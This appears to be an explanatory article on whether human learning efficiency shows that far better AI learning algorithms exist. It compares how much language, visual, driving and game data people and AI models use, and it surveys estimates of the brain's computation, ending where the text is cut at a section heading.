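# Does human learning efficiency show that much better AI learning algorithms exist?

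## What is the argument from human learning to better algorithms?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, whereas developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word.

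Some researchers take this contrast as proof that much better learning algorithms exist, because the human brain already uses one. If they are right, AI could improve faster than forecasts based on adding data and hardware suggest, perhaps with AI systems searching for these algorithms themselves. Others think the comparison is misleading because newborns don't start from nothing, they take in much more than words, and their brains are much larger than any current model, at least when measured by the number of connections.

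### The terms of the argument

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill. If one program plays a video game well after two hours of practice and another needs two hundred hours to play as well, the first is a hundred times more sample-efficient. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, tracked progress in sample efficiency on Atari games and simulated control tasks. Benchmark scores alone can't measure this progress, because simulators make practice easy to add and a better score may only reflect more practice.

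Compute efficiency similarly measures how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Researchers count training computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A method that trains a model to a certain exam score with 10²⁴ FLOP is ten times as compute-efficient as one that needs 10²⁵.

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into skill, and a trained model is the result. A network trained on chess by DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero is of little use at Go, but the same algorithm can master Go if run again on that game. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses this example to argue that a better algorithm discovered on one kind of task would probably work on many others.

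A prior is whatever a learner assumes or knows before it sees a given set of data. An experienced cook can learn to make a new soup from one reading of the recipe, while someone who has never seen a stove can't learn it from one reading of the same recipe.

Headroom is the gap between the efficiency of today's learning algorithms and the best possible efficiency. If a skill now takes 20 trillion tokens and an ideal method would take 2 billion, the headroom in data is a factor of 10,000. Nobody knows how much data the ideal method would need, but human learning can provide a lower bound on the headroom. If people can learn a skill from a certain amount of data, the best possible learner needs no more than that, provided the comparison counts everything people bring to the task.

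### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 if *p* is 50 percent and 4.6 if *p* is 1 percent. A procedure called backpropagation calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the penalty, and the program shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. The program repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

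Developers then fine-tune the trained model, adjusting its parameters on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts (for example, by whether code passes its tests), and training makes the better attempts more likely. Patel describes this as manufacturing data, because the company uses computation to find good solutions and then trains the model to predict them. It works only if the model already has some chance of finding a solution, so companies also pay human experts in every field they care about to write out worked examples. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while one common training method has the model try it hundreds or thousands of times. Most of the work of training large models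 now goes into the data. In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Albert Gu suspects that this is because the models learn inefficiently, so people have to prepare the material beforehand.

Unlike all of these stages, in-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters. If a user pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool, the model can use the tool correctly in its next reply because the manual is now part of the input it predicts from. Knoche (2026) notes in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that an input of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and that the model loses whatever it learned from that input when the conversation ends.

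A slow, data-hungry training process can therefore produce a quick learner. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compared two kinds of learning in small networks. Ordinary training works in any domain but needs many samples, while networks that had already been trained at length to learn within one domain could then learn from few. The two kinds of learning can also work together. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), researchers adjusted both a language model's parameters and its input text, and on reasoning tasks this was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning on the parameters alone. How sample-efficient AI is depends on whether we start counting at the random parameters or at the finished model, just as how quickly a teenager learns to drive depends on whether we count from the first lesson or from birth.

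### The argument in five steps

Few people state the whole argument in one place. The version below combines its parts and lists each premise with the question that tests it.

1. People reach a given level of skill with far less data than current models. This is a matter of measurement: how much data do people and models need, counted in the same way?
2. The difference does not come from evolution, from richer senses or from the size of the brain. Did evolution do the pretraining? What happens when experimenters remove human priors, or give them to machines? And can current methods, including larger models, learn from less data if given more computation?
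3. So the difference comes from the learning algorithm. If that is right, it should persist after pretraining, which makes it important whether trained models learn new things as quickly as people.
4. The brain's algorithm, or one as good, can run on computers. How much computation does human learning take?
5. Researchers, human or artificial, can find it. Here the evidence is about research itself, and about what AI systems can already contribute to it.

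The argument attributes human learning efficiency to a better learning algorithm by ruling out other explanations, and Patel gives the most direct version. Patel says evolution is not the explanation because the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold the parameters of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Patel also argues that the senses do not explain it, since blind and deaf people miss a large part of the sensory stream and are no less intelligent for it. Brain size is not enough either, because a standard formula relating a model's error to its size and training data implies that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. Patel has another reply to the evolution explanation that does not depend on these numbers. If pretraining merely catches up with evolution, a pretrained model should learn its next skill as efficiently as an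 educated adult does, and Patel thinks it plainly does not.

The argument works by eliminating other explanations, but its list of them is incomplete. One missing explanation is that children choose what to look at and ask questions, while a model in pretraining learns from whatever text it is given. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need vastly fewer of them. The essayist Gwern Branwen found this explanation unconvincing in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), because children often pick badly and will watch the same video hundreds of times. Gwern also considers several other explanations, including the senses and having a body, and finds none satisfactory. But Gwern reports that neural networks look roughly as sample-efficient as people in narrow like-for-like tests, such as training on child-sized datasets or picking up a task in context, which is hard to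 reconcile with the whole argument. Gwern's own solution is to train enormous networks in large, rapid steps on small and varied datasets. This would change the learning algorithm as defined above but keep most of today's machinery, and Gwern labels the idea "unlikely".

The argument also depends on what "a given level of skill" means. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to predict the next token better than people do, yet it is far worse than they are at almost everything people use language for. So humans may have no advantage to explain in next-token prediction, the skill that pretraining directly trains. The argument has to be about reasoning, conversation and practical work, where it is harder to tell when two learners have reached the same level.

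### Less data or less computation

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion could be either that AI could learn from less data (headroom in data) or that it could learn with less computation (headroom in compute). People easily infer the second from the first, but the first does not imply the second.

A rule of thumb for the cost of training makes the difference visible:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* × *k*

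Here *C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of distinct tokens and *k* the number of times the model goes through them. The six counts about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens once uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another method might reach the same skill from only 100 billion tokens by training a model ten times larger and going through the text fifty times. It would use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its sample efficiency would be 100 times higher and its compute efficiency five times lower.

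The figures are invented, but real systems can also learn more from the same data by using more computation. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (D'Oro et al., 2023) trained game-playing agents with about ten times the usual number of parameter updates per interaction with the game, resetting some or all of the parameters along the way so that the extra updates would keep helping. With this extra computation, the agents did much better on a benchmark that allows only about two hours of play.

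Human learning is better evidence that algorithms could learn from less data than that they could learn with less computation. We can start to estimate a child's data by counting the words the child hears, but any estimate of the brain's computation has to convert the activity of neurons into FLOP, which is contentious. A brain that learns a great deal from each sentence may also be doing an enormous amount of computation on it.

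Compute headroom matters more than data headroom for how fast AI could improve on fixed hardware. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems do so faster, but nobody adds chips, so computation is the scarce input. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given skill, the same chips can train a more capable model or run twice as many experiments of the same kind, some of which may lead to the next improvement. Halving the data needed while the computation stays the same brings no such gain directly because, as Forethought points out, researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

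Data headroom still matters where data is scarce, as it is for most jobs outside software. Forethought expects AI to become extremely good at AI research first and then to design a highly sample-efficient algorithm, after which a few months of collecting ordinary, messy data might be enough to automate much of the economy. Better sample efficiency could also help AI research indirectly. Today's models learned current techniques from millions of tutorials and code files, which won't exist for a technique that an AI invented last week. This would be less of a problem for a model that learns well from a few pages. Poor sample efficiency matters less for common, well-documented work, because a company trains a model once and, as Patel observes, spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

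### Opposite readings of the same gap

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks current AI lacks a major ingredient and expects a sudden advance once somebody finds it. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could then run human-level AI, and even train it from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does, and uses sample efficiency as supporting evidence.

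Yarrow Bouchard makes much the same diagnosis in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post lists data efficiency among six problems that stand between current systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think, plan and learn as competently as a person. The others are hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalization and reliability. Bouchard holds that language models have made no progress on any of them. Because basic science is unpredictable, Bouchard thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and that its arrival can't be predicted beyond that. Bouchard also doesn't expect AI to solve these problems by itself, since people would first have to build an AI that can invent things.

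That last point has held up least well. Early in 2026 Knoche cited a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and reports of models helping with current research in mathematics and physics, and AI systems have gone well beyond that since. A commenter on the post also disputed the claim of no progress at all, citing OpenAI's o3 model, which had reached human-level scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the solver must infer a pattern from a couple of examples. Bouchard thought the result was interesting but too small to change his conclusion. The argument from unpredictability still stands, but if nobody can predict when the missing idea will come, it could come soon.

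In "Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap", a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche disputes the diagnosis that Byrnes and Bouchard share, arguing that most of the gap is an artefact of comparing people with years of experience to networks that start from nothing, or large brains to small models. Knoche accepts that real gains in sample efficiency are still possible, but expects most of them to require extra computation. If so, human learning gives little support to the idea that human-level AI could be trained on a gaming card.

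## How much data do people and models need?

We have the best records for language, for both people and models. For decades, psychologists have recorded what young children hear, and several AI companies publish the size of their training sets. The estimates for seeing, driving and playing games are rougher and depend heavily on what we count as data.

### The words children hear

In the 1980s the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley visited 42 families for an hour a month. They scaled each hour up to a fourteen-hour day and projected that poor children would hear 30 million fewer words than well-off children by age four. They usually came in the early evening, when families talk a lot, so their totals were probably too high. Many researchers now use LENA, a small recorder that a child wears in a pocket all day. Its software separates the voices and estimates how many words adults speak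 within about ten feet of the child. In 70 hours of audio that people also transcribed, the software's count averaged 2 percent too low.

Researchers in Denver collected 3,213 twelve-hour LENA recordings from 329 families with children between two months and four years old. The average child heard about 12,700 adult words in twelve hours, and after early infancy this number did not change with age. At that rate, a child would hear 4.6 million words a year and 60 million by age 13. The true total must be higher, because the count leaves out television, other children and overlapping voices, and because older children also read. *Beyond adult speech* (Bulgarelli, 2026) argues that speech from other children deserves much more attention than it gets, since children all over the world spend a lot of time with one another.

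BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, uses 100 million words as a rough estimate of what a person encounters by age 13. Entrants may train on either 100 million or 10 million words, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. The larger figure fits the Denver recordings reasonably well after allowing for reading and for everything the recordings leave out.

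The number of words children hear varies widely between families. In Denver, a child in the most talkative 2 percent of homes heard about 20,500 more words in a fourteen-hour day than a child in the quietest 2 percent, or 30 million more over four years. Hart and Risley's gap therefore does exist, but between extreme households. The gap by age four between children whose mothers had finished college and the rest was about 4 million words. *Does age moderate the influence of early life language experiences?* used recordings of 107 British families, made over three full days each. Recordings of British children in the same age range, two to four, contained between 3,177 and 45,478 adult words a day.

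Comparing cultures is harder. Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1001 children from 6 continents*, pooled recordings from cities, farming villages and communities that also forage. They counted stretches of speech instead of words, so their counts can't be converted into lifetime word totals. The mother's education did not explain how much adult talk a child heard, which conflicts with the Denver result. Children who heard more adult talk did speak more, producing 27 more utterances an hour for every 100 extra adult utterances. This is a correlation, and talkative children may also get their parents to talk more.

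Cultures also differ in how much of this speech adults address to the child. Before age three, the share was almost ten times higher in Chicago than among Yucatec Mayan families in Mexico. According to The Transmitter, children in cultures with very different amounts of child-directed speech learn language at about the same rate. But in a small study of Spanish-learning toddlers, those who heard more speech directed at them had larger vocabularies, while the amount of overheard speech was not linked to vocabulary size. If only directed speech counts as data, the human total could be several times smaller than estimates based on the recordings.

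Hearing more words seems to help children learn language somewhat. Coffey and Snedeker's *How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?* combined 71 studies with 4,760 participants because earlier studies had found a positive link but used very different designs. In the Denver data, adult word counts explained at most 8 percent of the variation in children's language scores. That relationship is weak given how much word counts vary, which suggests that most children hear more words than they need.

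Children who hear little speech matter more to the argument about algorithms than average children do. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a low estimate of about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five and around 30 million by age 20 for someone who does not read. Its high estimate is a million words a month, plus two or three books a week from later childhood, for a total of about 400 million by age 20. Frank notes that a child near the bottom of this range can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

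Patel's figure of 200 million is well between these limits. He assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour. At fifteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 197 million words in eighteen years. The hourly rate is nearly double the Denver average, but it is within the range of averages reported in studies of English-speaking homes, from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. It may be low for someone who reads a lot.

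### The text models read

The training set sizes that companies publish have grown to tens of trillions of tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion, then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images to make *Kimi K2.5* (2026). According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek trained the larger version of its V4 model on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 32 trillion. Many companies keep their numbers secret, so Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions for the leading models is an estimate, and its upper half is higher than any of these published figures.

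The amount of text in a token also depends on the tokenizer, the system that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can put several words into one token. With any of the other tokenizers the paper compares, the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens. A 20 percent error hardly matters when the ratio is in the hundreds of thousands. Treating tokens as words, as Patel does, adds a further error of about a third.

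At three quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words. That is about 250,000 times BabyLM's 100 million words, 60,000 times what Frank's avid reader has experienced, and 800,000 times what his 20-year-old from a quiet home has.

### From a thousand to a million

Estimates of how much more data models use than people range from a thousand to a million times because they compare different models and different people. The Transmitter reports that a typical language model is trained on more than a trillion words, a thousand times what a 13-year-old has encountered. By BabyLM's figure of 100 million words, the ratio should be ten thousand. Frank estimates that models use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data as children, and at least 1,000 times as much as the most literate adults. He used models from 2020 to 2023, which were trained on between half a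 trillion and 3.6 trillion tokens. Patel gets a ratio of nearly a million by assuming a model at the upper end of his range, since 200 trillion tokens divided by 200 million words is a million.

Much of the difference between Frank's answer and Patel's comes from the models they compare with children. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on 500 billion tokens by Frank's count, and DeepSeek's V4 was trained on 66 times as many. The ratio of a model's data to a child's grew because developers added data that was available and made the models better, not because learning algorithms got worse. It therefore depends on how much data developers choose to use, which is only an upper limit on how much a model needs for any particular skill.

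A fairer test would fix the skill and look for the smallest training set that produces it. Frank wrote in 2023 that a model trained on a human-sized amount of text could produce little more than incoherent autocomplete and could not learn from examples in its input. BabyLM aims to improve on those results, and its entrants have done so. Frank also warned that children and models are tested differently. Psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while AI researchers give models hard exams, so a model may fail a task that a child would also fail in the same form.

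Comparing word counts is also difficult because models learn a wider range of things than one person does. A training set of 25 trillion words contains about 125,000 times as many words as Patel's adult takes in, but the resulting model has also learned far more. It can write in dozens of languages, program, summarize a tax ruling and recall obscure novels. Motif 3's developers deliberately mixed general text with mathematics, code and Korean. Nobody knows how much of the data a model would still need if it only had to know what one educated person knows. Dividing the total by the number of languages or professions would give too low an estimate, because what a model learns about one usually helps with others.

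Even so, by any reasonable estimate, people encounter fewer words than language models do. Frank estimates that a very well-read adult has encountered only about a thousandth as many words as GPT-3 was trained on, but he judges that adults pass most of the tests that researchers give these models. Either people learn more from each word, or they get a lot of their information from sources other than words.

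### What the eyes add

The obvious place to look is the senses. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made a well-known estimate of visual experience in lecture slides at Harvard in 2024. He took 2 million optic nerve fibres, assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, and counted 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life:

2,000,000 × 10 bytes × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

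For the model, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By these figures, a four-year-old has seen about 57 times as much data as a large language model has read.

Ten bytes is 80 bits, and a fibre in the optic nerve seems to carry far less than that. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured the signals from guinea-pig retinas that were viewing naturalistic scenes. They estimated that a human retina, with about a million output cells, sends roughly 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre. The two eyes also see mostly the same thing. If the second eye adds 20 percent, the total is 12 million bits a second. By age 12 a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds:

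1.2 × 10⁷ bits × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Training sets for language models have grown since LeCun's slides. In 2025, Meta reported using 40 trillion tokens to train Llama 4 Scout. A token is about four characters long, and each character carries only about one bit of information because English is predictable, so the set holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the 12-year-old has seen about 15 times as much information as the model has read. If we use the text's storage size instead, at 16 bits a token, the ratio falls to about 4.

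Fifteen is probably too high, because the calculation removes the predictable part of the text but leaves in much of the predictable part of the visual data. A child who sits in the same classroom for an hour learns little from seeing the wall in the last fifty minutes, although the retina keeps sending signals about it. Other estimates are higher. One from 2024 puts the intake of all the senses at a billion bits a second, which over 200 million seconds would be more than a thousand times the text set.

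Patel comes to the opposite conclusion by counting in tokens. He thinks a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood through all the senses, which would still be hundreds of times fewer than a leading model. A total of 100 billion tokens works out to about 300 per waking second, while the retinas send 12 million bits per second. Patel's number makes more sense than LeCun's if most of those bits are useless for learning, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of the visual stream a good learner can use.

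Models increasingly learn from images as well as text. Byrnes objects that a comparison that counts what people see should also count the images companies use in training. This correction is no longer small, since Kimi K2.5 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. It reduces people's advantage in sensory data, so that advantage explains less of the gap between the number of words people and models learn from.

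### People without sight or hearing

Patel and Byrnes both claim that blind and deaf people are no less intelligent than others. Patel cites no studies, but research on blind and deaf children supports much of the claim.

Blind children tend to say their first words some months later than sighted children, and most of them catch up. They come to understand words such as "look" and "red" surprisingly well, even though they have to learn what these mean from how people talk. Lifelong loss of sight, the richest sense, therefore delays language learning somewhat but doesn't prevent it.

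Deaf children vary much more, depending on when they first have a language they can fully perceive. Those with deaf parents see sign language from birth and reach its milestones at about the same age as hearing children reach those of speech. But most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign. Some of them have no language they can fully perceive until they start school, and they often still have trouble with grammar after decades of signing. They also do worse in sign language than people who started signing at the same age but had learned a spoken language before losing their hearing in childhood.

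Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, provide something close to a natural experiment. Children often receive them around their first or second birthday, after a year or two of silence. The signal they then hear is degraded because the electrodes reach the inner ear at only a limited number of points. As a group, these children trail hearing children in spoken language, and earlier implantation is generally associated with better results. The comparison between early and late recipients is imperfect because families who get an early diagnosis may differ in other ways.

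A child can do without most visual data, but going without language in the early years does lasting damage. This is good evidence against the idea that people are intelligent because of how much visual data they receive. It is weaker evidence against the same idea about sensory data in general, because a blind toddler still handles a cup, drops it, hears it break and hears somebody complain. A model that reads about cups has none of these experiences.

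It is uncertain how much sensory data a blind child receives. Byrnes recalls that vision makes up more than 99 percent of sensory data, although he had not checked the figure and calls the counting method controversial. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventh of the information in the 40-trillion-token text set. A more generous guess is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position together carry about as much data as vision. The blind child would then still have received 15 times as much data as the model, and rich sensory data could still explain the gap.

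Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent, but he gives no count. A deaf child in a signing family may see a lot of conversation, though probably less of what others say to each other than a hearing child overhears, because the child has to be looking to catch it. The children from quiet homes in Frank's estimate are better evidence for the same point.

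Deafblind people would be the most informative case, but they are few and hard to compare. Helen Keller, the usual example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. People who are deafblind from birth often have other disabilities, and many learn only a little language. These cases don't show how much a healthy brain could learn from touch alone.

### Models that see what a child sees

Researchers can give a machine recordings of what a child sees, instead of estimating the value of that experience. In SAYCam, the best-known set of such recordings, three young children wore a head camera for about two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses the 194 hours from one of them, "child S", recorded between the ages of 6 and 30 months. If the child was awake twelve hours a day, that is about 2 percent of what the child saw in those two years.

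In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on an even smaller part of it. They used 61 hours of recordings from a single child, less than 1 percent of the same waking time, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). The network received still images from the video, each paired with what people were saying at that moment. It turned each image and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training made the lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched pairs. Afterwards the list for a word such as "ball" was similar to those for pictures of balls, even though no one had programmed in what an object is or that words name things.

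Vong's team had hand-made transcripts for only part of one child's recordings, so the result depended on that child. Vong and Brenden Lake then used speech-recognition software to transcribe much more for *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025). This gave them seven times the data and let them repeat the experiment with each of the three children. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours from 31 children. *EgoBabyVLM* uses it to train models that match pictures to words and models that generate text about pictures. It tests both kinds on words that occur in their training data, which is fairer than using a vocabulary list made for adults or for models trained on the web.

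These experiments are the best evidence that a general-purpose network can learn something from a child's own data. But the skill is modest. Child S's labelled test images cover 26 categories, and picking the right picture for a word is far short of using words to ask for something. The network's task is also easier than the child's because people have already transcribed the speech.

Data preparation can also let in knowledge that no infant has. For *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), researchers cut the SAYCam recordings into short clips and kept only those in which the video and speech matched well enough. They measured the match with X-CLIP, a model whose knowledge of pictures and words comes from far more data than a child's camera records. The remaining set was child-sized, but the filter had removed mismatches that a child has to recognize alone, such as hearing "we need to call Grandma" while looking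 at a spoon.

Children may also see unusually good training data. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) examined how eight kinds of object appeared in head-camera images of mealtimes, taken from recordings of 100 infants up to two years old. It attributes the infants' ability to generalize to their repeated experience of individual objects. An infant sees the same cup from hundreds of angles and only a few other cups, while a typical image collection from the web has thousands of cups and one picture of each. If this mixture makes quick generalization possible, part of the human advantage comes from the data, and today's algorithms could benefit from similar data. The argument needs to be tested by training the same network on both kinds of collection at equal size.

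### Driving

A teenager can learn to drive in 20 to 30 hours, or 600 to 900 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with the company's supervised self-driving software on. If all those miles were necessary practice, Waymo's cars have needed at least 200,000 times as much as the teenager, and Tesla's more than 10 million times as much.

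But teenagers have spent sixteen years looking at moving objects and judging distances before their first driving lesson. At fifteen waking hours a day, that is about 88,000 hours. Again assuming 30 miles an hour, Waymo's fleet has driven for 6.7 million hours and Tesla's for 333 million, so the ratios of fleet hours to human hours drop to about 76 and 3,800. Patel also counts these early years and still finds a difference of three to four orders of magnitude. That fits Tesla's fleet but is too high for Waymo's, unless one adds the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation.

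Fleet mileage is also a poor measure of training data, because an hour on an empty motorway may add nothing to the software's training and the company has little reason to use all of it. The software and the new driver do not reach the same level of skill. New drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, and they keep improving for years after the test. A company that wants to run cars without a driver has to do better than a newly qualified 17-year-old, and most of its data may go into handling rare events that the teenager has never met either.

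The size of the car's computer also matters, because the model that steers the car has to run on it. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. A human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, connections that researchers loosely compare with parameters, so by this measure it is more than 4,000 times larger. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same performance, and a model that must react in a fraction of a second can't make up for its size by taking longer over each decision. Both companies already train their software in world models, which are learned simulators of traffic, so a lack of simulated practice is probably not the problem.

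Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours with a fleet's whole record is unfair. He proposes instead giving any known general learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then 30 hours in a real car. He is confident that it would not drive like a person, because this approach would be so much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done that somebody would have tried it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The algorithm might work but produce a model that is too large for a car or too expensive to train, which would also explain why no such model is on the roads.

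Robots show a similar contrast. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. We can't calculate a ratio of the data each needs, because the robots have not reached the goal. The operator also has a lifetime of experience using hands, and only has to learn how the arm differs from them.

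### StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which players build an army and fight while seeing only part of the map. It first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play at roughly ten minutes per game. Then it played against versions of itself for 44 days and reached Grandmaster, the top league on the public servers.

DeepMind did not publish the amount of self-play in years, but its technical details allow an estimate. Twelve training setups each received about 25,000 new steps a second, and one step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average:

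12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds

This is about 13,300 years of play. A person can become competitive in well under a year, so the model played more than 13,000 times as much as a person needs to, even if we count every hour of the person's time as play.

Grandmaster, the top league, is a higher standard than "competitive", however, and people who reach it have usually played for years. If reaching it takes 10,000 hours, which is a round number for expertise and not a measurement, a person needs 1.14 years of continuous play, and 13,300 years is about 12,000 times as much. The 13,300 years are also the total for many programs, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. Each of the twelve setups accounts for about 1,100 years, although the best program would not have become so good without the rest.

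Human players also know a lot before their first match. They understand that a tank is dangerous and that high ground is useful, they read the labels on the buttons, and they watch experts and copy their openings. AlphaStar got some of this knowledge from the games it imitated. DeepMind also had little reason to limit self-play, because a simulator produces as much of it as the computers can handle. Researchers have designed agents that need much less play, at least on simpler games. Some of them beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after two hours of play.

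People also disagree about whether a program's games against itself count as data. Byrnes would count all 40 million of AlphaZero's self-play games when comparing it with people, because a person who replays a chess game in their mind also uses waking time, during which they take in little else. One could instead count only the real games a program needs to learn the rules, and treat the rest as simulated practice. For a company with plenty of computers but little real-world data, the number of real interactions is what matters.

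The table below lists the comparisons. The driving rows assume an average speed of 30 miles an hour. A ratio below one means the person had more data.

| Skill | Human data | Machine data | Machine ÷ human | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, counted in words | 30 to 400 million words by age 20 | About 25 trillion words (DeepSeek V4) | 60,000 to 800,000 | The model learns many languages and professions |
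| Language, with a person's vision counted in bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text (Llama 4 Scout) | About 0.07 | Much of vision is repetitive, and blind people manage without it |
| Matching common words to pictures | About 8,800 waking hours between 6 and 30 months | 61 hours of one child's video | About 0.007 | The child learns much more than this in the same time |
| Driving, lessons only | 600 to 900 miles | 200 million miles (Waymo) to 10 billion (Tesla) | 200,000 to 17 million | The teenager has 16 years of earlier experience |
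| Driving, with earlier life included | About 88,000 waking hours | 6.7 million to 333 million hours | 76 to 3,800 | The model has to fit in the car and drive more safely than a beginner |
| StarCraft II | Under a year to play competitively | About 13,300 years of self-play | More than 13,000 | AlphaStar reached a higher level, and simulated games are cheap |

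## How much computation does human learning take?

Researchers estimate the computation behind human learning by working out how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, then multiplying that speed by the number of seconds a person spends learning.

The best-known estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any mental task a person can, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might use fewer.

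### Three ways to estimate the brain's speed

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting the signals between neurons. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre that branches out to many synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of what one spike does to the next neuron takes about one FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated:

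10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

This range is meant to cover learning as well as thinking, although Carlsmith calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. Learning might fit within the range partly because some of its processes are slow, so a computer would not have to recalculate them at every spike. Even if learning tripled the computation required, as it does in a language model, the difference would hardly matter in a range this wide. Carlsmith also assumes that the brain's other signals, such as slow-acting chemicals, add little to the total.

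A second method estimates the brain's computation from machine vision. A small image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP a second at the ten pictures a second that people can recognize. Carlsmith supposes that this task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, which is itself 1 to 10 percent of the brain, and that a machine would need 100 times more computation to do it as well as people. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith describes the two assumptions as "very made-up", and other reasonable choices give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

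The third method starts from the brain's energy use. The laws of physics set a minimum amount of energy for erasing a bit of information, and ordinary computers erase bits with every operation. An ideal computer of this kind running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP a second. The brain may not work through such operations, so this is not a strict ceiling, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

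In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

### From one second to a lifetime

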